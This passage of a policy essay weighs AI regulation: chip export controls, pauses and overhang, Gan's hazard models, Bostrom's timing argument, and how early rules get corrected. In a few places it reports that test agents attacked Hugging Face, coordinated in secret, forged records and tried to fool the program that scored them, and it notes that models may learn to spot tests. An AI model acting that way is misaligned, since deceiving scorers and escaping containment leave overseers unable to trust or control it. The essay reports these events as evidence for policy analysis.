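The volunteers had a few pounds at stake and decided alone, while an AI company has a board, lawyers, investors and a reputation to protect. Their disasters in the game hurt nobody else. More importantly, both players always played under the same rules, so the experiment does not show how people respond when only their rival is restricted. A future version could require one player to choose Safe for several rounds and compare the opponent's choices with those in an ordinary game.

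### Export controls on AI chips

American export controls are the largest real-world test of one-sided restriction, although in this case the restricted side is the rival. The United States tightened its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China in October 2022 and added more in 2023 and 2024. The controls test whether Chinese developers fall further behind or find other ways to get the computing power they need.

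*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls made AI development in China more expensive and less predictable. Developers could not legally buy the best chips and had more trouble obtaining computing power in bulk. If this keeps Chinese companies well behind, American companies may feel less pressure to cut corners, as in Fudenberg and Koh's example of the firm that is two units ahead. How much a longer lead improves safety depends on how many of the extra months companies spend on safety work.

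Critics of the controls point to DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, which became famous for needing relatively little computing power. But *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* points out that DeepSeek trained them on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market to comply with earlier American limits. The models' success could mean that the controls forced DeepSeek to become efficient, or that the controls still let it buy good chips. Developers everywhere also want to save computing power, so DeepSeek might have found some of the same methods without the controls.

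Similarly, an increase in Chinese chip production counts against the controls only to the extent that they caused it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that China's 2023 rules on generative AI encourage home-grown chips, software and computing infrastructure. Those rules came after the first broad controls, which fits the critics' argument that controls push China toward self-sufficiency. But a government that wants to lead in AI has good reason to build its own chip industry anyway.

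Smuggling makes it harder to know how strict the controls are in practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the controls assume officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect shipments through third countries and stop buyers from renting equivalent computing power. The controls provide none of these abilities. If a Chinese developer trains a strong model on smuggled chips, that shows weak enforcement rather than efficiency brought on by scarcity, but an outsider may be unable to tell which explanation is right.

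The policy has also changed too often to allow a clean before-and-after comparison. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the Trump administration rescinded a broad new framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. A license requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip led to a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold inventory. In January 2026, a final rule introduced case-by-case review for exports of H200-class chips to China, which the government had previously refused by default. A model released this year may depend on chips bought under several sets of rules.

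Even a precise measurement of how far Chinese models trail American ones would not show what the chip controls achieved, because nobody can observe what the gap would have been without them. If the gap is eight months, the controls doubled it if it would otherwise have been four months, but shortened it by a third if it would have been twelve. Changes in the gap are also hard to interpret, because they partly reflect how quickly American companies advance. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that chip controls can't stop a Chinese lab from publishing a model it has already trained, so a long gap in capability doesn't keep dangerous people from getting existing models.

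The effect may also change direction over time. For example, the controls might keep Chinese developers a year further behind until 2030, but leave them six months closer afterward because China built its chip industry sooner. The controls would then widen the gap if the most dangerous AI arrived in 2028, but narrow it if that AI arrived in 2032. So two people who agree completely about chips could still disagree about the controls because they expect AI to advance at different speeds.

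They might also disagree about how careful Chinese developers are. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* reports that China requires security assessments and algorithm filings for domestic public AI services, but its rules give it no power to recall copies of Chinese models held abroad. These requirements don't show that Chinese developers are as careful as American ones about the most serious risks.

### Relocation and withheld products

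Companies could also respond to the EU's AI Act by relocating or by keeping products out of Europe. Relocating would achieve little, because the Act covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Keeping a model out of Europe would avoid the Act, but the company would give up its European customers.

A late European launch is weak evidence that this has happened. EU privacy or competition law might be the real obstacle, or the company might be short of computing power. A company lobbying against the Act also has a reason to blame it for any delay. To link a missing product to the Act, we would want to know which duty the company could not meet and whether it released the product once that duty changed.

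Withholding a product from a regulated market is also different from moving dangerous research out of it. If a company trains a model in California and doesn't sell it in Europe, Europeans lose its benefits, but the danger from training it stays about the same. Overall risk would rise if the company skipped tests it would otherwise have run for the EU. It could also rise if European customers switched to a model from a less careful developer.

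*Sovereign by necessity?* describes a case in which American export law led to frontier models being taken off the market. In 2026, a government letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, partly because some foreigners work legally in the United States, so it disabled the models for everyone, including Americans, whom the restriction was not meant to affect.

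## Whether slowing development buys safety or adds exposure

A slowdown could be dangerous even if every rival obeyed it. A pause, a speed limit or a slow approval process gives safety researchers more time, but it also leaves people exposed for longer to the risks of existing AI, and developers may stockpile chips for the next models. Whether delay lowers overall risk depends largely on how much the researchers learn in the extra time.

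### Belrose's case against a pause

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause training of models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that such a pause would make catastrophe more likely.

Belrose thinks people make AI safe by trial and error. Nobody gets a complex system right the first time, so researchers have to watch a model misbehave, correct it and watch again. During a pause, they could test their ideas only on GPT-4 or weaker models, and she thought developers could already align GPT-4 (make it pursue the goals they intend) fairly well. She points to the years before 2020, when safety researchers had nothing like a general AI to study. In her view, their mostly theoretical work achieved very little and spread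 misleading ideas.

She also expects almost all of the danger from misaligned AI to come from sudden jumps in capability, and she fears that a pause would end in such a jump. If each model is only slightly stronger than the last, developers can use well-tested models to help align the next one.

She is writing about the pause she thinks governments would actually adopt, which would cover only some countries, leave chip development alone and end abruptly once other countries began to catch up. She also opposes a worldwide pause, because she thinks the power needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny, but she leaves most of that argument to other writers.

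Belrose put the burden of proof on supporters of a pause, since governments don't pause most new technologies. One reader of Belrose's essay replied that most technologies carry almost no risk of catastrophe, so the usual practice is a poor guide to AI, and thought the main question was whether other countries would join. Another critic defended a pause as a stopgap until governments agreed on stronger international rules. Belrose asked whether the stopgap would be worse than nothing if they never agreed, a question that supporters of a national pause need to answer.

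Readers also doubted that GPT-4 was as well aligned as she believed. One reader thought that researchers could not reliably distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that has learned to behave well only in situations like those in its training.

No government imposed the pause, so nobody has tested her prediction. Developers went on to train much stronger models, and some later events support her point about trial and error. In July 2026, the agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated with each other and forged records, behavior that researchers could hardly have studied in GPT-4.

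The same attack counts against her optimism. She argued that training would almost surely remove a secret plan to harm people, because it adjusts everything inside a model and plotting doesn't earn better ratings. But the July agents seem to have been looking for ways to fool the program that scored them, and such deception can earn a better score. This is only indirect evidence about what training rewards, because the agents were being tested rather than trained.

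Her argument about GPT-4 also weakens as models improve, because a pause today would leave researchers with far more capable systems to study than a pause in 2023 would have. Amodei, who called in September 2026 for slower capability gains, thinks today's models make safety research much more productive than it was a few years ago. If he is right, the need for trial and error is a reason to delay a pause but not to rule one out.

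### Overhang

An overhang is unused computing power or know-how that builds up during a slowdown and allows a fast jump afterward. *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the 2023 debate, describes the worry that sudden progress would replace gradual progress, which lets developers fix mistakes in fairly simple systems.

Belrose expected the computing power a dollar buys to keep doubling every two and a half years, as it did from 2006 to 2021. It would then be 16 times greater after a ten-year pause and 256 times greater after twenty years. Lifting the pause in stages would make the jump more gradual, but she doubted politicians would manage it.

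At that rate, a dollar buys only about 32 percent more computing power after a one-year pause. The larger danger in a short pause is that companies keep buying chips. If a developer's total computing power doubles every six months, as it might during a boom, it quadruples in a year. But a company that can't train stronger models might buy fewer chips or use them all to serve customers, so the size of the overhang depends on how investors respond to the pause.

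There seems to be no systematic study of whether technologies jump ahead after a pause. Biologists voluntarily stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and in 2014 the US government stopped funding some research that makes viruses more dangerous to study them. Both moratoriums ended within a few years. Neither is a good test, because an overhang requires something that builds up during the pause and can be used all at once when it ends. Biology had no close equivalent of stockpiled computer chips. A useful study would compare the speed of progress after a pause with the earlier trend, then check whether accidents became more common.

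### State hazard and step hazard

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, leaves out competition between labs and asks what a delay is worth. The model covers the same stretch of development as Gan's model of three racing labs, and that stretch takes 18 months at full speed. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control.

Gan distinguishes two sources of danger. State hazard comes from operating a model, and it adds up month by month. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes.

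A pause only postpones the step hazard, because the lab takes the same steps later. It also adds state hazard, because the current model stays in operation for longer. To lower risk, the pause must therefore produce safety knowledge that makes later models less dangerous. If the lab afterward follows the same path as before, the value of one month's pause is

*mA* − *w*,

where *m* is the safety knowledge gained in a month, *A* is the hazard still ahead and *w* is the hazard of standing still for a month. Multiplying *m* by *A* gives the later hazard that the new knowledge removes.

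In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent. A cumulative hazard of *H* gives a probability of 1 − *e*^(−*H*), so 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. A month of safety research adds 0.086 of knowledge, which removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The first model is still fairly safe, with a state hazard of only 0.002 a month. At the start, a month's pause is therefore worth

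0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117.

A 12-month pause reduces total hazard by less than twelve times as much as a one-month pause, because each month of research removes a share of the hazard that remains. After a year, the hazard ahead has fallen from 1.386 to 0.493. Waiting has added 0.018, for a total of 0.511, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 40 percent.

Pausing gets less attractive as the models get stronger. The table, calculated from Gan's formulas, shows how productive safety research would have to be for a pause to break even, if the risk at full speed stays at 75 percent.

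| Month in which the pause starts | Hazard still ahead | Hazard of standing still for a month | Share of later hazard that a month of research must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.018 | 1.4% |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.051 | 4.8% |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.183 | 24% |

At the assumed rate of 8.3 percent, a pause that begins after month 15.9 raises risk. About two-thirds of the danger still lies ahead by then, but the current model is more than 30 times as dangerous to keep running as the first was. An early pause would lower risk even if safety research were only one-fiftieth as productive as Gan assumes.

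Gan assumed the fall from 75 to 40 percent rather than deriving it from the model. Both figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, which gave the 40 percent for a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treated that system as a 12-month pause at the start, then set the productivity of safety research so that such a pause would produce 40 percent. The break-even points follow from the model, but they depend on those judgments and on how Gan spreads the danger over the 18 months.

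Gan also leaves out the rival and instead limits any delay to 12 months, because the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped. If a pause made the rival faster or less careful, that would be a further drawback.

### Slowdowns that teach nothing

If nobody learns anything during a pause, *m* is zero and the pause always raises risk if the lab then follows the same path at the same speed. But a lab whose computing power kept growing during the pause would move faster afterward, so it would spend less time with each of the later, more dangerous models. In Gan's scenario, still with no learning, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 of hazard while the lab waits and removes 0.201 later, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises risk.

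In this case the overhang makes the world safer, the opposite of what Belrose expects. They disagree because Gan assumes that an advance is equally dangerous whether it takes a month or a year, while Belrose thinks a fast advance is much more dangerous because it leaves less time to notice and correct mistakes. Gan accepts that catching up quickly could add risk if Belrose is right. Nobody has measured how the danger depends on speed, so Gan's model doesn't settle whether an overhang is harmful.

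A slowdown can take forms other than a pause. The next table shows how much each of six rules changes the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points. The first five rules delay development by up to a year, and the last causes no delay. Gan adjusts the hazards so that the risk at full speed is 75 percent in every column.

| Rule | Safety research as productive as assumed | A quarter as productive | Produces nothing |
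|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power for safety research and for customers | −58.6 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
| 12-month pause, with the freed computing power used for safety research | −54.8 | −20.8 | −4.9 |
| 12-month pause, with all computing power used for customers | −12.3 | −6.4 | −3.6 |
| Cap on the monthly hazard | −10.5 | +24.5 | n/a |
| AI research may use only older models | −6.8 | +12.1 | +16.8 |
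| Minimum share for safety research, taken from customers | −29.1 | −7.4 | 0.0 |

The cap on the monthly hazard has the most surprising result. It limits danger directly, yet it raises the chance of catastrophe by 24.5 points if safety research is weak. The lab has to advance very slowly to stay under the cap, and a low hazard adds up over time. For example, a hazard of 0.02 a month for 60 months adds up to 1.2, more than the 0.9 from a hazard of 0.05 a month for 18 months. The cap has no figure in the last column because a lab without any safety knowledge could never reach the final capability level under it.

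This result depends partly on keeping the risk at full speed fixed at 75 percent. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, and this also makes development at full speed more dangerous, the original cap lowers risk from 93.5 to 88.1 percent. But the cap then delays development by almost 33 months, far longer than the rival would need to catch up.

The requirement to use older models for AI research does badly because it slows the lab most near the end, when the models are most dangerous to keep in operation. The last rule in the table does not raise risk in any of these three cases, because it moves computing power from customers to safety research without slowing development. Customers get less service as a result.

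### What a regulator could promise

Suppose a regulator wants to promise that the monthly hazard will stay below about 5 percent and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late. In Gan's scenario, the final model would exceed the hazard limit 57 times over without any safety knowledge, so researchers would have to halve its hazard almost six times. If the lab used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take about three months, and all of them together about 17. Development could last at most 30 months, the usual 18 plus 12 of delay.

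If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, the halvings alone would take more than 30 months, and no rule could achieve both promised results. A lab also needs some time and computing power for development, so the minimum productivity required is probably higher than 57 percent.

Gan describes one policy that keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed value. The lab spends 12 months on safety research alone, then develops its models on the original schedule. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so matching the original pace takes one-eighth of it instead of one-half, and the rest can go to safety research. At 69 percent productivity, this leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. But customers receive no service for 30 months, which few companies could survive. Gan does not know whether any policy would work if productivity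 is between 57 and 69 percent of the assumed value.

Many people think the starting risk is far below 75 percent. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys in which the typical AI researcher's estimate was 5 to 10 percent. The two productivity thresholds stay the same when Gan repeats the calculation with starting risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, because Gan scales the cap down with the risk and assumes that a pause removes the same proportion of the hazard. On that assumption, a 12-month pause at the start would lower a 25 percent risk to about 10 percent, and a 5 percent risk to about 2 percent. The check shows that the thresholds don't depend on a very high starting risk, but it doesn't measure how productive safety research is.

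### Bostrom on the cost of delay

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts a cost that Gan leaves out, the people who die while they wait. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that cured aging and disease could have saved many of them. Bostrom supposes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching it immediately gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching it when

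(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97 percent.

A short delay in launching AI does much less harm than never launching it. In Bostrom's basic model, about 2.5 percent of people die each year. If the risk of launching now is 10 percent, each person has a 90 percent chance of surviving the launch. Waiting a year improves that chance if the risk falls below 7.7 percent, because 97.5 percent of people would live to see the launch and more than 92.3 percent of them would survive it. This calculation omits Bostrom's later refinements, such as giving less weight to years in the distant future.

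Under the assumptions of Gan's check, a one-year pause would lower a 10 percent risk to about 4 percent. A pause that reduced risk that much would be worthwhile even counting every death it fails to prevent. Bostrom recommends launching as soon as possible when the risk is low and safety research is slow, because people would die during a delay that added very little safety.

He often favors a later pause, because he expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the system they worry about. They could test it directly and use its abilities in their own work. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly rapid progress, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best course is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months, or a few years, before deploying it widely. In some, he would even speed up the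 earlier development.

Gan finds that an early pause is best if safety research stays equally productive and its results carry over fully to stronger models. If research instead becomes three times as productive by the end of development and half of the early knowledge loses its value, the best time to start a 12-month pause is month 9.2 of the 18 months that development takes at full speed. Starting then lowers the chance of catastrophe by only about 3 percentage points more than pausing immediately. If development at full speed takes 36 months, the best start is month 26.1 and the advantage grows to about 6 percentage points.

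Bostrom's late pause looks better partly because his main calculations treat a finished system as harmless until its developer deploys it. When he assumes instead that ordinary mortality doubles once such systems exist, the best pause is somewhat shorter. The attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was still testing, which suggests that the danger from undeployed systems deserves more weight. A late pause requires much better containment than OpenAI had in July.

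Bostrom lists ways a pause could backfire. A pause that came too early might seem pointless, making people less willing to accept one later. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military programs, and a temporary ban could become permanent. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these are.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately considers only people alive today. He explains in an accompanying note that he set aside the question of how to minimize existential risk, and that other factors matter in deciding which timing is best overall. His 2003 work showed that very long delays could be worthwhile if future generations count and the delay makes their existence more likely. In the discussion of the paper, he defends the narrower view as one component of a more complicated ethics. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly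 an argument for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in the present circumstances.

Deaths from old age are a real harm of delay and could make a pause a bad idea, but they aren't part of overall risk as defined here. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that more advanced AI would have prevented does count, because it is another route to catastrophe. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs dangers of this kind against the risk of launching superintelligence. Waiting lowers overall risk as long as safety improves faster than the other dangers accumulate. If those dangers had a 0.1 percent chance of destroying humanity each year, waiting another year would be justified if it raised the chance of a safe launch by more than about 0.1 percent.

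### The productivity of safety research

Gan's and Bostrom's arguments both depend on how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, which nobody has measured. Amodei believes today's models have made this research much more productive, which is encouraging but doesn't give regulators a number they can put into a rule. Reed (2026) interviewed Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, about the leading companies' plans for keeping superintelligence under control. Irving thinks the plans could work, but nobody has a strong argument that they will.

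Researchers could measure part of the answer by recording how often agents break their instructions before and after a new training method, then checking whether the method still works on the next, stronger model. This would show how well safety knowledge carries over to stronger models, which helps determine whether an early or a late pause is better. The method's effect on the chance of losing control of AI altogether would still be uncertain, because a model that breaks fewer rules in tests might only be better at recognizing when it is being tested.

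## Whether early rules can be corrected

Nobody knows how fast safety research will progress or how rivals will respond to a rule, so a government that regulates AI early will get some things wrong. The harm from its mistakes depends largely on how long they last. Opponents of early regulation expect bad rules to persist for decades, while supporters expect legislatures to improve them as they learn more.

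### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the underlying problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A technology is easy to control when it is new, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, controlling it is slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded gasoline. Today the harm is obvious, but so much else depends on cars that changing them is difficult.

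Both sides of the debate use this argument. Opponents of early regulation stress how little regulators know at first, and often cite the closely related "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than the law. *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser in The Regulatory Review, gives an example that supports their case. When steam trains were new, the authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the much greater danger of exploding pressure vessels. Supporters of early regulation stress that regulators lose control later, because once hospitals, banks and armies rely on AI, they will resist any rule that takes it away.

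Collingridge's dilemma applies to laws as well as technologies. A statute is easiest to rewrite before companies have organized themselves around it, which is also when legislators know least about its effects. Opponents of early regulation fear that a bad law will become entrenched, and supporters fear that a dangerous technology will, but Collingridge's argument doesn't show which would happen faster.

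It also makes control sound harder than it has been. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that rich democracies have limited the harm from many new technologies since the 1970s. They did best when the harm came through a familiar mechanism, as when a very new engine emits pollutants that chemists already understand. They also did well with nuclear power and aviation, where a few competent organizations could build in several layers of protection. They struggled when the harm came through a mechanism new to scientists, such as chlorofluorocarbons destroying the ozone layer, or when it depended on how people chose to use a technology.

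The article lists AI among technologies so loosely defined that a rule can easily cover too much or too little. Frontier AI may be easier to control than that suggests, because only a few companies can train the most powerful models. But some of its dangers are new, including the secret coordination among OpenAI's agents in July.

As a remedy, Collingridge advised people who must decide in ignorance to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can soon undo it. This advice gets less attention than his dilemma. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that writers on responsible innovation cite him much more than they engage with his ideas.

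Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend on it without some ability to predict the mistakes. For example, nobody in 1908 could have budgeted for monitoring air pollution. He concludes that people developing a technology should pursue some options that are easy to correct, but need not require this of every option. For a law, much of the drawback of flexibility is uncertainty, because a company that expects the rules to change every year may put off investing in compliance.

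### Lock-in and environmental review

Dickinson and Frazier's main example of a law that persists without proof of its worth is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970. It requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Dickinson and Frazier report that an average environmental impact statement may cost between $250,000 and $2 million, and that the Government Accountability Office found little information on the costs and benefits of these reviews.

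Other critics go further, arguing that NEPA now harms the environment by holding up wind farms, solar plants and power lines. If they are right, NEPA closely parallels an AI safety rule that raises risk. Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, offer some support. They studied 355 large projects that completed an impact statement between 2010 and 2018, and found that opponents had taken nearly two-thirds of the solar projects to court, a higher share than for pipelines.

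Those figures show that NEPA burdens clean energy too, but not that it increased pollution. Many solar and wind farms stand on private land and never need a full federal statement. A lawsuit may delay a project without stopping it, and without NEPA, opponents might have sued under another law. To find the net effect, researchers would also have to count the harmful projects that the reviews stopped or improved. The lack of information that Dickinson and Frazier mention makes it hard to show either that the law succeeded or that it backfired.

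NEPA is better evidence that laws are slow to change. Congress added deadlines and page limits for the environmental reviews it requires in 2023, more than fifty years after passing the law. But seat-belt laws have also persisted, and they save lives every year. Lock-in prolongs the benefits of good rules as well as the harm from bad ones, so it isn't by itself a reason to expect harm.

Rules that are hard to repeal can raise overall risk if they tend to get worse with age. Suppose a rule lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points in its first year, but its effect worsens by 0.2 points each year as AI changes. It lowers risk by 0.3 points in the second year and 0.1 in the third, then starts to raise it. If the legislature repeals the rule after three years, the rule will have lowered risk by a total of 0.9 points. If the rule stays in force, the reductions and increases cancel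 out after six years, and after ten it has added a total of 4 points of risk. The concern about lock-in is therefore strongest for detailed rules about a fast-changing technology.

### Correcting and weakening the EU's rules

Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser reply that governments get more than one chance to regulate AI, because people make regulations and can change them when they understand more. They add that waiting is also a decision, because it lets the technology develop without public control, much like letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up. But they concede that rules tend to persist even when new evidence supports changing them, because agreement is hard to reach and institutions value stability.

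The EU has already amended its AI Act. The European Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, and they entered into force as the Digital Omnibus on AI on July 27, 2026. According to TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (2026), this was six days before many of the Act's "high-risk" duties were due to start. These duties cover systems used for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. The Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027, and the duties for AI built into products such as medical devices now start on August 2, 2028.

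According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the EU gave two reasons for the delay. The technical standards were late, and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Without the standards, companies would have had to meet broad legal requirements with little guidance.

A change corrects a rule if it lowers overall risk or gives the same protection at a lower cost, and merely weakens the rule if it saves money by giving up protection. Politicians describe both as simplification, which makes them easy to confuse. Asking what fault the legislature found in the rule, and whether the change fixes it, helps to tell them apart.

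The postponement is partly a correction by this standard, since it responds to a real fault and gives officials time to fix it. But it also permanently removes some protection. The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market before the new date only if the system's design later changes significantly, although a separate rule applies to systems meant for public authorities. A private employer's hiring tool launched in early 2027 could therefore escape duties that the original timetable would have imposed.

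Other changes are harder to classify. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that companies must register less information, and that some medium-sized firms now get the simpler paperwork and lower fines once reserved for small ones. Neither change addresses the missing standards. Whether the two changes reduce protection depends on how useful the lost information and larger fines would have been. The Omnibus also strengthened the Act by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

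People also disagree about why the EU acted. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser report that some commentators saw the influence of the Trump administration, which had pressed the EU to loosen its rules on American companies. Civil society groups feared losing protections they had worked hard to win. Raposo (2026), by contrast, thinks in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time.

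The Omnibus is still good evidence against the strongest claims about lock-in, because the EU amended a major law about eight months after the Commission proposed the changes. But the high-risk duties had not yet started, so few companies had built their business around them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes how legislators separated the AI amendments from a larger package to beat the August deadline. They are still negotiating the package's changes to the GDPR, which companies have had to obey since 2018. This fits the idea that established laws are harder to change, although the deadline could also explain why the AI amendments passed first.

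The postponed duties have little to do with catastrophic risk, and the EU did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. The main lessons for frontier rules are that a legislature can act quickly when it faces a deadline and that postponing a rule is easier than rewriting it.

### California's review clause and compute thresholds

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year whether to update the definitions that decide which models and developers the law covers. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. The department can only advise, so the legislature has to pass a new law to change the definitions. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission, by contrast, can change that threshold without a new act of the European Parliament.

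Compute thresholds will need this kind of revision, but critics disagree about whether to raise or lower them. Legislators should raise the thresholds if ordinary models will soon exceed them, and lower them if better algorithms will let dangerous models stay below them, but both conditions can hold at once.

Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year, while the largest training runs grow fourfold every year. After three years, a developer could use only 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations to match a model that originally took 10²⁶, and the largest runs would have grown 64-fold. A legislature would have to divide its threshold by eight to keep covering the same dangerous ability, or multiply it by up to 64 to cover only the leading developers. It would have to choose between these aims before it could write a formula to update the threshold automatically.

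A developer can get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer on each task or by running many copies together, and can also train a small model on the answers of a large one. A threshold for training misses much of the ability gained in these ways, however often the state adjusts it.

Raising a threshold corrects the law if the models it exempts are harmless, but weakens the law if some are dangerous. The state can't determine which is true by counting training operations. It would need test results for models above and below the threshold, including models whose developers aren't currently required to give it any information.

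### Whether weak rules lead to stronger ones

A legislature might later strengthen a weak rule. Many supporters of mild AI laws expect this, while others fear that people will lose interest once a law is in place.

Psychologists have studied a similar effect in individuals, called the foot-in-the-door effect. People who agree to a small request, such as displaying a small road safety sign at home, are supposed to be more likely to agree later to a larger one, such as displaying a very large sign. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research*, a 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues, found mixed results, with some experiments pointing in the opposite direction.

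A second meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found a correlation of only 0.17, under the best conditions, between making a small request first and getting agreement to a larger one, so the first request explained about 3 percent of the variation in people's responses. The effect required a request that would help others. The reverse strategy, making a large request that is expected to be refused and then a smaller one, had a similar correlation of 0.15. California followed that order when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and later signed the milder SB 53.

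We can learn very little about legislation from foot-in-the-door experiments. *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) explains the effect through processes such as a person's wish to be consistent and changes in how they see themselves. A legislature has no single self-image, its members change at elections, and they answer to voters and lobbyists who never agreed to the first law.

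Research on climate policy is more relevant. *Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy* (Meckling, Kelsey and colleagues, 2015) argues that government support for renewable energy created industries that later backed stricter limits on carbon. The Illinois law could have a similar effect by creating a market for AI auditors, who would gain from broader audits. Dickinson and Frazier fear this same process. Groups that benefit from a rule can lock in a bad one or help to strengthen a good one.

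*Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) found the opposite effect in six experiments. People were less likely to support a carbon tax if they could also choose a mild measure that enrolled households in green energy by default. This effect disappeared when the researchers played down the cost of the tax and explained how little the default would achieve. If people think about AI in the same way, supporters of mild laws should avoid exaggerating what those laws do. But the participants were giving opinions in a study, and a real legislature might respond differently.

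American state laws have become somewhat stricter so far. New York set a shorter reporting deadline than California, and Illinois added an audit requirement. The first law may have made the later ones easier to pass by giving other states a text to copy. But AI also became more capable meanwhile, so lawmakers might have wanted stricter rules anyway. A mild state law could also make stricter ones harder to pass if it encourages Congress to block new state requirements, as the proposed FRONTIER Act would.

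### Acting while learning

Economists have studied how fast society should adopt a technology that might be harmful. Their answers depend mostly on how people learn about the harm and whether they can withdraw the technology afterward.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) favor slower adoption. Gans (2024) explains in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that they assume society learns about the harm as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Under that assumption, waiting delays the benefits but lets society learn about the harm before the technology becomes impossible to remove.

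Gans assumes instead that people have to use AI to find out whether it is harmful. In his model, society chooses how widely to use AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, wider use in the first period makes people more likely to notice the harm before the second.

The table applies his set-up to an invented case. AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but there is a 35 percent chance that it also does damage of 3 in each period. A gain or loss in the second period counts for 90 percent as much as one in the first. The study in the last row has a 50 percent chance of finding the damage if it exists, and can be done without anyone using AI.

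| How people learn about the damage | Can they stop using AI? | Best level of use in the first period | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | Yes or no | 0% | 0 |
| By using AI | Yes | 100% | 0.54 |
| By using AI | No | 46% | 0.09 |
| By studying it | Yes or no | 0% | 0.27 |

In this example, if people can't learn whether AI is safe, they should not use it, because the expected damage of 1.05 is greater than the benefit. If they learn through use and can stop, they should use it fully at once. They expect a loss of 0.05 in the first period, but they find out whether AI is safe and keep using it only if it is. If they can't stop, they should start at less than half of full use. If a study can reveal the damage, they should wait for its results.

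Learning through use makes sense for the harms Gans has in mind, such as misinformation and lost jobs, but much less sense if the first sign of harm is an irreversible catastrophe. But small failures can reveal a larger danger, as the July attack did. The case for early use depends on such warnings coming before any irreversible harm.

Gans adds that governments could support several different designs of AI, so that regulators have an alternative if the main one proves harmful. Otherwise, as in Collingridge's problem, developers may have advanced so far with the first design that switching is impractical.

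In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), people learn about a technology's danger both from scaling it up and from the passage of time. A firm can scale the technology up but never back down. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It also wants to take more risk than society does, because it doesn't bear all the harm or because it gets an outsized share of the gains.

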